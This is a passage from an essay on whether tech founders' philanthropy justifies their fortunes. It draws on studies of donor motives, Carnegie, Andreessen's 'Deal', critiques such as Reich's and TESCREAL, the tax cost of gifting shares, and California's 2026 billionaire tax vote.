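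Giving What We Can had a strong incentive to find that it had influenced these donors, so the result is credible, but the question covered only that one organisation. The donors may have picked up effective altruist ideas from Singer's books or from GiveWell, and rich people may not like to admit that anyone influenced them.

### Donations that follow political interests

Self-reports can't show whether a gift also served the giver's business. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) looked for signs of this in the grants that the foundations of large American companies made to charities across the country. When a member of Congress joined a committee that dealt with a company's business, the company's foundation gave more to charities in that member's district, and its political action committee, which makes openly declared campaign donations, did much the same.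 A company that gave to charities only because a district needed help would have no reason to respond to a committee appointment.

From these patterns they estimated that 6.3 per cent of corporate charitable giving might be politically motivated, about 2.5 times what the companies' political action committees gave. In a later paper, *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), Bertrand and colleagues found that charities became more likely to comment on a proposed federal regulation after receiving money from a company that also commented on it. These charities' comments also resembled the company's more closely than other charities' comments did.

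Broockman's florist experiment and Bertrand's study of grants point to different motives, but their results are compatible. A founder can sincerely believe that regulation does harm and still have a foundation that donates where it helps his company. By Bertrand's estimate, about 94 per cent of corporate giving has no detected political motive, although some of it may serve other business purposes, such as advertising.

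The records come from company foundations with professional staff, so applying this to founders' personal gifts is an inference. But the same method could test whether Anthropic and its founders tended to give when a recipient gained power over AI policy, using a decade of their gifts, such as the company's $50 million to San Francisco.

### Moral arguments and small donations

In 2020 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman announced the winner of a contest for the best philosophical argument for donating to charity. The winning argument, by Singer and Matthew Lindauer, described children going blind from trachoma, an eye infection that costs as little as $25 to treat, and asked readers what they would pay to save their own child's sight. Online participants had a one in ten chance of winning $10 and decided beforehand how much of it to give away. Those who read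 the winning argument gave $3.98 on average, compared with $2.58 for those who read unrelated material.

That is a rise of more than half, but the argument won partly because it came with a vivid example. *Engaging Charitable Giving* (Schwitzgebel, McVey and May, 2022) compared arguments with a story about one child whom donations had helped. The story raised gifts by about $1 out of $10, while plain arguments raised them in some versions but not in others.

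Karlan and Wood (*The Effect of Effectiveness*, 2017) tested a message more typical of effective altruism on people who had already given to an anti-poverty charity. Some received a fundraising letter with scientific evidence that the charity's programme worked, and others received the usual emotional appeal. The evidence did not change giving on average, but it raised giving among people who had previously made larger gifts and lowered it among those who had made small ones.

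That pattern may not extend to the richest donors, because the larger donors in the experiment gave only hundreds of dollars. If it did, evidence would matter most to the richest donors, and Tuna's hundreds of interviews with experts would look less unusual. The experiments also measure one decision made minutes or weeks after reading, while the effective altruist surveys suggest that people can agree with an argument for years and still donate less than it implies they should. Researchers could use the same design to test accelerationist ideas by having some participants read Andreessen's 50:1 argument, then offering everyone a choice between donating their winnings and investing them.

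### Whether good deeds excuse bad ones

Moral licensing is the tendency to behave worse after doing something good, as if the good deed had earned some credit. In *Sinning Saints and Saintly Sinners*, Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin (2009) asked 46 students to write a story about themselves using kind, unkind or neutral words, then invited them to donate up to $10. Students who used kind words gave $1.07 on average, those who used neutral words gave $2.71, and those who used unkind words gave $5.30.

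*Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* (Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues, 2014) reported experiments with 105, 150 and 940 people, none of which confirmed the earlier result. Three of the researchers then combined 91 studies in a 2015 review and found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. At that size, a person who had just done or recalled a good deed would behave worse than someone who had not about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

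The published studies in the review showed larger effects than the unpublished ones, which suggests that journals preferred positive results. Kuper and Bott (2019) corrected for this in two ways in *Has the Evidence for Moral Licensing Been Inflated by Publication Bias?* One correction reduced the effect to 0.18, which would lower the 59 per cent to 55, and the other left no effect.

Moral licensing is a poor explanation for Bankman-Fried's fraud because the effect is small at best and comes from laboratory experiments on minor choices. His story does fit the theory, since he had given money away and promised far more. The experiments also don't test Ellison's account. Licensing concerns people who accept a rule but feel entitled to break it, and she described a man who did not accept the rules against lying and stealing.

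### How people judge a giver who gains

Newman and Cain (2014) found in *Tainted Altruism* that gifts can make people think less of the giver, whereas critics who accuse founders of legitimation assume that gifts impress the public. In one experiment, participants read about a man who volunteered at a woman's workplace to win her affection. Those who read that she worked at a homeless shelter rated him as less moral than those who read that she worked at a coffee shop, even though his work at the shelter had helped homeless people.

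A third group read both versions and recognised that helping at the shelter was better than doing no good at all. Newman and Cain argue that people who read about mixed motives compare the man with someone who would have helped for nothing, while people who read about plain selfishness don't think of that comparison.

A company like Anthropic, which says it builds AI for humanity's benefit and has made its founders billionaires, invites the unfavourable comparison, while an investor who says openly that he wants to make money may escape it. This inference applies results from short stories about strangers to famous people whom the public already likes or dislikes. If it holds, promising to give away a fortune is a risky way to defend it, particularly when the promise visibly helps the business. Founders would benefit if people compared them with other billionaires instead, and the Giving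 Pledge encourages this by publishing a list of its signatories.

People who come to think better of a billionaire may still not want to tax him less. In *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?*, Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues (2015) surveyed more than 4,000 Americans online and gave some of them information about inequality. The information made them much more worried about inequality but hardly changed their views on taxes, partly because they did not trust the government. But support for the tax on large inheritances roughly doubled among those who learnt how few estates pay it.

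Those participants learnt about incomes and taxes, not gifts, so the result only hints at how gifts affect opinion. Distrust of government could make gifts more persuasive, because someone who expects officials to waste a billionaire's money may prefer that he give it away himself. Researchers could test this by telling one group what a founder has promised to give, another what he has given and a third nothing, then asking all three how heavily he should be taxed.

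## Does giving justify a fortune?

The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie argued in *The Gospel of Wealth* (1889) that rich men could reconcile the poor to great fortunes by giving those fortunes away. He thought large-scale industry had made goods so cheap that a labourer had more comforts than a landlord had a few generations earlier. Competition, in his view, richly rewarded the few people who could run such businesses, leaving them with more than they could sensibly spend. Carnegie considered this system good for society even when it was hard on individuals, so he asked only what the owner should do with the money.

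Carnegie saw three things a rich man could do with his fortune. He could leave it to his children, which Carnegie thought usually harmed them. He could leave it to the public when he died, but he would deserve no thanks for that, because he couldn't keep it anyway. Or he could spend it for the public while he was alive. Carnegie favored the third, and wanted the rich man to live modestly, provide moderately for his family and manage the rest as a "trustee for his poorer brethren".

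Most modern defenders of big fortunes leave out Carnegie's support for heavy estate taxes. He wanted the state to take at least half of a millionaire's estate, partly to push rich men to give sooner. He himself gave away about $350 million, roughly nine tenths of his fortune, before he died in 1919.

Carnegie also thought a rich man would spend the money better than his workers could. He compared the Cooper Institute, a free college in New York, with the same sum paid out in higher wages, and thought workers would have wasted much of it on "the indulgence of appetite". Milestone Documents' *Andrew Carnegie* notes that he cut wages whenever he could while planning his gifts, and that dangerous conditions in his mills killed and maimed hundreds of workers. Who Built America?'s *Excerpt from Carnegie's The Gospel of Wealth* mentions a satirical reply that a "Workman" published in 1894.

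### "The Deal"

Marc Andreessen described a Silicon Valley version of this bargain, which he calls "the Deal", in an interview that the Hoover Institution recorded shortly before Donald Trump's second inauguration. In the 1990s, he said, everyone he knew assumed that an entrepreneur would build a company, improve the world with its technology, make a lot of money and then donate it. The press admired such an entrepreneur, presidents invited him to the White House, and his obituary would call him an entrepreneur and a philanthropist.

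Liberal Currents' *Marc Andreessen Is a Traitor* quotes Andreessen telling Ross Douthat of the New York Times that by giving the money away "you absolve yourself of all of your sins". In Andreessen's account, the entrepreneur gets approval in return for giving, so he has less reason to give once the approval stops. Carnegie held that the rich owe their surplus to the public whether or not anyone thanks them.

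Andreessen says the Deal ended in 2013. In his account, the Iraq War, the financial crisis and the Occupy Wall Street protests had radicalised students, who then took jobs at technology companies and pressed them to police hate speech and misinformation. "The kids turned on capitalism in a very fundamental way," he told Douthat, according to the extract in *Ross Douthat and Marc Andreessen in The New York Times*. He also blames elite universities for teaching these students and Democrats for holding the industry responsible for Trump's first victory. He accuses the Biden administration of trying to kill the cryptocurrency business.

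Giving did stop earning automatic praise at about that time. When Mark Zuckerberg and his wife, Priscilla Chan, promised 99 per cent of their Facebook shares to good causes in 2015, critics attacked them for using a limited liability company instead of a charity. But Andreessen's political history doesn't fully match his account. Raw Story notes that he backed Republican presidential candidates as early as 2012, before the date he gives for the break, and he supported Hillary Clinton three years after it.

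Liberal Currents denies there was ever a deal, because Americans have argued about taxes, regulation and billionaires since at least the 1930s and many never accepted the terms. That seems right about the public, but Andreessen's account is better evidence of what founders expected in return for their gifts, which was admiration and a supportive government.

His remark about sins combines three separate questions: whether the gift is good, whether the giver gained the wealth fairly, and whether one person should decide how to spend so much. The answers can differ. A thief who buys malaria nets does good with money he should return. A singer whose fans all paid gladly may give her earnings to a useless charity. Parents may object to a founder choosing how schools teach, even if he earned his money fairly and spent it well on those schools.

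### How the giver made the money

In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Immanuel Kant wrote that rich people can afford to be generous mostly because an unjust government has favoured them. He doubted that their help deserved to be called beneficence. If he was right about a particular fortune, a gift from it only returns part of what the giver should never have had.

This objection is hardest to answer when the wrong has identifiable victims. Suppose an employer illegally withholds $5,000 a year from each of 1,000 workers and spends the $5 million on malaria nets. At GiveWell's estimate of $5,500 per life saved, he saves about 900 people a year. He still owes his workers the $5 million, and only they can forgive the debt.

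Most effective altruists would agree that the employer should pay his workers. But they can use Singer's argument to answer anyone who concludes that his gift was worthless. The child in the pond survives whether the rescuer is kind, vain or guilty, and the same is true of a child protected by a net. If the employer is never going to repay his workers, it is better that he buys nets than a yacht.

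Accelerationists would say that most founders have no such debt, because their wealth reflects value they created. The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the classic version of this argument in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his example, a million fans each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends the season $250,000 richer. Every fan preferred the game to the quarter, so Nozick asks who could complain. Bezos makes the same argument on a larger scale when he says that customers choose to pay Amazon.

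Nozick's argument works best for someone who sells his own skill in an open market. It works less well for a company that has driven out its competitors, since its customers may have no alternative, and it doesn't cover people harmed by a product they never bought.

The question is also harder to answer when public money helped create the fortune. Liberal Currents traces Andreessen's first fortune to Mosaic, a web browser he helped write at the University of Illinois, home to a federally funded supercomputing centre. He then co-founded Netscape, which sold its own browser and was bought by AOL for billions. Andreessen himself told the Hoover Institution that the centre and the government's computer network were preconditions for everything that followed.

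Thousands of other people could have used the same publicly funded network and didn't found Netscape, so the funding doesn't make the fortune undeserved. The funding does give the public some claim on part of the fortune, though nobody can calculate how much. A gift is a poor way to meet that claim because the founder chooses who benefits, whereas voters could decide how to spend a tax.

### Power without a vote

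In *Just Giving* (2018), the political theorist Rob Reich treats a very large gift as an exercise of power. Voters can remove a politician who ruins their schools, but not a foundation's trustees. An American donor can write his foundation's purpose, appoint its board and let it operate forever, with tax breaks that other taxpayers pay for.

Emma Saunders-Hastings goes further in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022). She argues that even a well-meant gift that works can create an unequal relationship, because the recipients come to depend on a donor who decides what is good for them. Her objection would remain even if the tax breaks were abolished and there were better evidence about which charities work.

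In 2010 Zuckerberg gave $100 million to reform the schools of Newark, New Jersey. He announced the gift on Oprah Winfrey's show with the mayor and the governor, and many residents first heard of the plan that way. A team led by Thomas Kane of Harvard later found that pupils had begun to make faster progress in English but not in mathematics. This modest success doesn't answer Saunders-Hastings's objection, because parents still had little say. But the state had run Newark's schools since 1995, so Zuckerberg wasn't taking power from a board that residents controlled.

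Reich himself partly defends foundations. He argues that politicians who face an election every few years avoid projects that may fail or take decades, while a foundation can try them and let governments adopt the ones that work. Carnegie's library grants also gave voters some say. Before he would pay for a building, a town had to provide the land and promise money every year for upkeep, and some towns refused.

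Effective altruists can add that the people they most want to help have no vote in rich countries. American agencies value each American life saved by a safety rule at about $13 million. By GiveWell's estimate, the same money spent on malaria nets would save more than 2,000 lives. A child in northern Nigeria can't vote against this, so a founder who pays for the nets is hardly overruling her. The argument is strong for global health but weak for schools in New Jersey, and it doesn't show that private donors do better than governments. America's programme against AIDS, which the government credits with saving about 25 million lives, has done more than any founder.

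Andreessen takes a bleaker view of democracy. In The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, he said that every society in history has been an oligarchy and that small elites always govern, for better or worse. If so, the objection to one man's power is much weaker, since somebody like him will always have it. But Andreessen objects when he dislikes the elite. In a conversation with Sam Harris that Philanthropy Daily quotes, he blamed "a coalition of billionaires" for electing prosecutors who were soft on crime, a complaint close to Reich's.

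Some ways of giving reduce the donor's power more than others. MacKenzie Scott's gifts without conditions leave her with less say over the money than a foundation of her own would.

### Protecting the system that creates the need

In *Winners Take All* (2018), the journalist Anand Giridharadas argues that the rich support reforms that don't threaten their own position. He says they will pay for a mentoring scheme in a poor district but won't campaign for the taxes that would fund its schools properly. In *No Such Thing as a Free Gift* (2015), Linsey McGoey makes a related point about Bill Gates, whose foundation buys medicines for poor countries but who has also defended the strict patents that help keep medicines expensive.

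The philosopher Amia Srinivasan brought the charge against effective altruism itself in a 2015 review of MacAskill's first book. She thought the movement asked what one person could do with a given sum and so left the distribution of money and power as it was. In a public talk, *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, Alice Crary (2026) adds that effective altruists treat giving like investing and look for returns they can calculate. But the injustice that a protest movement fights, she says, is often invisible to anyone who doesn't know the history behind it. She also thinks the approach encourages very rich people to see themselves as the greatest altruists in history.

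MacAskill considers it a misconception that effective altruism ignores systemic change. The cost-effectiveness formula can also be applied to politics. A donor could save about 180 lives by spending $1 million on malaria nets. If a $1 million campaign had a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning a reform that would save a million lives, its expected value would be 1,000 lives, so it would rank above the nets. Moskovitz and Tuna's grantmaker has spent well over $100 million on reforming American criminal justice.

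But nobody knows whether the chance of success is one in a thousand or one in a million, and a cautious donor will tend to pick malaria nets. MacAskill's reply also doesn't answer Giridharadas's point about self-interest, because prison reform doesn't threaten a software billionaire's interests. A better test would be whether founders fund campaigns that would reduce their own wealth or power, and few do.

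Critics would also have to show that gifts weaken the demand for reform. If donors stopped paying for bed nets, more children would die, and it is far from obvious that governments would respond with fairer trade rules or cheaper drugs. Without evidence that they would, the likely deaths seem a good reason to keep giving while campaigning for reform.

### Distant benefits and present harm

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres bring a different charge against the founders of AI companies. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), they argue that a family of ideologies drives the race to build AGI. The letters stand for the following:

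- Transhumanism, the hope of using technology to outgrow human limits
- Extropianism, a libertarian form of transhumanism from the 1990s
- Singularitarianism, the expectation of runaway machine intelligence
- Cosmism, the wish to spread minds through space
- Rationalism, the online movement around Eliezer Yudkowsky
- Effective altruism
- Longtermism

Gebru and Torres trace the bundle to twentieth-century eugenics. They say that engineers can test a bridge because they know what it is for, but nobody can test a machine that is supposed to do everything. They therefore want developers to build systems for defined tasks. They also argue that talk of utopia and extinction draws attention away from people whom AI companies already harm, such as badly paid workers who label data.

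Suppose a founder claims that his company lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. Counting only the 8.2 billion people alive now, that would save about eight lives in expectation. Longtermism also counts future people. If Earth can support a billion people for another billion years, and each lives for a century, then 10 million billion people may still be born, and the same reduction would save 10 million lives in expectation. Nobody can check a one-in-a-billion claim, so the founder could use it to excuse almost any harm.

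By the same calculation, if the company raises the risk by one in a billion, he has caused the loss of 10 million future lives. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* favours waiting millions of years for a small gain in safety, so it does little to excuse a company that is rushing. MacAskill also says in *What We Owe the Future* that it is usually wrong to do harm even when it would lead to a better outcome. Some founders may still cite longtermism to excuse present harm, but they have to ignore both of these points to do so.

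Unlike most effective altruists, Crary says longtermism came before their movement. Bostrom joined the Extropians' email list as a graduate student, co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. Toby Ord was working with him by 2006. Crary thinks that Bostrom made disreputable ideas from Silicon Valley respectable among philosophers, and that technology billionaires then paid for institutes that spread them. One of her examples is the $650 million that Vitalik Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute in 2021.

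Her dates are useful, but an idea can be true whatever its origin. Her example of the money also weakens the charge that the ideas provide cover. The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 open letter to ask AI companies to stop training more powerful models for six months. Buterin made his fortune in cryptocurrency, not AI, and sides with neither camp. The label "TESCREAL" also covers both people who want to ban advanced AI and people who want to build it next year, so we can learn little from it about what a founder will do with his money.

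Crary doubts that language models can become agents, by which she means beings that can step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. Companies already sell systems built on these models that carry out long projects with little supervision, and these systems could do a lot of damage whether or not they meet her definition.

The charge is more convincing as a claim about what executives focus on. An executive who devotes a whole speech to extinction in 2040 does not discuss his data workers in it. He could deal with both, and paying those workers properly would cost far less than a new data centre.

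### When the founder owes nothing

Carnegie believed that business improved the world and that the owner still owed his surplus to the public. Andreessen's claim that innovation is philanthropic at a ratio of 50 to 1 includes the first belief but not the duty to give. Crary quotes Musk as saying that his businesses "are philanthropy."

Under Singer's principle, past good deeds don't reduce a person's duty to help, so a surgeon who has saved a thousand patients still ought to pull a drowning child out of a pond.

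A careful accelerationist would answer that the founder does have a duty, and meets it by reinvesting. Axios illustrated Andreessen's idea of philanthropy with the example of someone who spends more than $220 million on property in Malibu. By the accelerationists' own standard, that money should have gone into startups, since buying houses doesn't speed up innovation. A duty to innovate would therefore limit a founder's spending on himself about as severely as Singer's argument does.

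### What a gift of shares costs the public

The public pays for part of every large gift through lost taxes. Suppose a founder owns $100 million of publicly traded shares that cost him almost nothing. He also has $400 million of other income in one year, taxed at the top rate, and has already used his $15 million U.S. estate tax exemption. Assume the share price never changes.

If he sells the shares, he pays 23.8 per cent in federal tax on the gain. If he holds them until he dies, his estate pays 40 per cent, but nobody pays tax on the gain, because the law treats his heirs as having acquired the shares at their value on the day he died. If he gives them to a public charity, he pays no tax on the gain and also deducts the gift from his income. Since the start of 2026, he can't deduct the first $2 million of the gift, which is 0.5 per cent of his income, and the deduction saves him at most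 35 cents on the dollar, for a total of $34.3 million.

| What he does with the shares | Income tax | Estate tax | Total tax | Left for his family | Charity receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells them and keeps the money until he dies | $23.8m | $30.5m | $54.3m | $45.7m | Nothing |
| Holds them until he dies | None | $40m | $40m | $60m | Nothing |
| Gives them away now | −$34.3m | $13.7m, on the tax he saved | −$20.6m | $20.6m | $100m |

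The gift costs the government about $75 million and the family about $25 million compared with selling the shares, or about $61 million and $39 million compared with holding them until death. In both cases the public pays for more than half of a gift made in the founder's name.

These figures depend on his circumstances. If his other income came from selling shares, which is taxed at a lower rate, the deduction would save him only about $18.5 million, and the gift would cost the public about $65 million compared with selling, or $51 million compared with holding. A founder who lived on a salary of $76,001 could deduct less than $23,000 a year, because a donor can deduct gifts of shares only up to 30 per cent of his income. He can carry the rest forward for five years and then loses it. Lawyers can also use trusts to reduce the estate tax, and if a family would have paid none anyway, the gift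 costs the government only the deduction. State taxes would add to the cost, especially in California, where the top rate is 13.3 per cent.

The charity may not spend the money for a long time. If the founder gives to a private foundation, the government loses about $58 million on the day of the gift compared with a sale, but the foundation has to pay out only about $5 million a year. A donor-advised fund has no minimum payout.

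The gift may still be good for the world. If the $100 million bought malaria nets at $8,000 per life saved, it would prevent 12,500 deaths, and Congress would almost certainly not have spent its $75 million that way. But the founder would get the same tax treatment for giving to a museum. Reich's objection is strongest here, because taxpayers cover most of the cost and have no say in the cause. The subsidy is also much larger for the rich. A nurse in the 12 per cent tax bracket who gives cash saves 12 cents on the dollar, while the founder saves 58 cents compared with selling his shares.

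### California's billionaire tax

In November 2026 Californians voted on Proposition 40, a one-time 5 per cent tax on the assets of anyone worth at least $1 billion who lived in the state on 1 January. Most of the money would have gone to health care, to replace federal funds that Congress had cut. Supporters expected the tax to raise about $100 billion, while the state's analyst expected tens of billions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google co-founder Sergey Brin spending more than $100 million* (2026).

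The economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman estimated that California's billionaires paid an average of 0.26 per cent of their wealth a year in state income tax from 2019 to 2025. Common Dreams' *Billionaire Google Co-Founder Pumps $102 Million Into Fighting California Wealth Tax* (2026) also gives their figure of 0.07 per cent for the four richest, including Brin and Zuckerberg. At those rates, the new tax would have equalled about 19 years of state income tax for a typical billionaire and about 71 years for the four richest.

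*Some rich Californians are giving away cash* (Altus, 2026) reported that some of the state's rich responded by using philanthropy, among other methods, to get their net worth below $1 billion. That makes sense only for someone near that threshold, since a person worth $20 billion would have to give away more than $19 billion to avoid a $1 billion tax. Carnegie similarly expected estate taxes to push the rich into giving, and such gifts can do good even though the motive is to avoid tax.

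The largest donors gave to politics instead. Ynetnews' *The 'Avengers' won* reports that about 80 donors put more than $333 million into Building a Better California, the group behind the campaign against the tax. Brin gave $102 million, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt more than $40 million, the investor John Doerr $40 million and Stripe's Patrick Collison $33 million. In the last six weeks, more than two thirds of the donations were shares, so the donors avoided capital gains tax on those too. On a $20 million gift of shares that had cost almost nothing, a donor would save about $4.8 million in federal tax.

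Brin, who was born in Moscow, compared the tax to the society he had fled as a child, according to Dolan and Iyer in *California voters reject one-time wealth tax on billionaires*. Five per cent of his $260 billion would be $13 billion, more than 120 times what he spent. But he had moved to Nevada before the date that decided who owed the tax, so he may have owed nothing even if it had passed. He may have opposed the tax on principle, or feared that California would dispute his move.

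Opponents' best argument was that the tax would cost the state money in the long run, since California depends heavily on income tax from rich people, who can leave. The Los Angeles Times column *Take a cue from the California billionaire unbothered by a targeted tax* (2026) says that about half a dozen billionaires had reportedly left, and that they would have owed about $27 billion, more than a quarter of the expected total. It adds that these billionaires, who include Brin, Zuckerberg and Larry Page, all have charitable foundations.

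Not everyone in the industry objected. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said he was "perfectly fine" with the tax, although he was among those who would owe the most. Common Dreams' *'I Know Where I Want to Live'* reports that John O'Farrell, a former partner at Andreessen's firm, called paying taxes a "patriotic duty" and said he would support a wealth tax on people like him, who are far from being billionaires. O'Farrell also thought the rich benefit from living in a society that gives everyone a chance.

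The campaign said little about philanthropy in its public case. Its organisers knew voters had little sympathy for billionaires, so their advertisements featured emergency workers and local groups. If decades of giving had earned the goodwill that Andreessen describes, the organisers would have had good reason to mention it. This is some evidence against the theory that giving protects fortunes from taxation, at least when people are voting on a specific tax.

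California voters rejected Proposition 40, a proposed tax on billionaires, by 52 per cent to 48, according to the Associated Press report in WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*. Opponents outspent supporters ten to one, but money may not have decided the result, because the Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, and the largest teachers' union also opposed the tax. In the same election, Colorado voters adopted a higher tax on incomes above $1 million and Washington state voters upheld one, which suggests that many people who doubted this tax still want the rich to pay more.

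Dario Amodei had advised billionaires to accept a well-designed tax before voters imposed a bad one. The donors in California instead backed Proposition 42, which narrowly passed and bans new state taxes on financial assets and business interests. Legislators can't override it, so unless voters repeal it, California's founders will decide how much of their shares to give away, and to whom, until they sell them or die.
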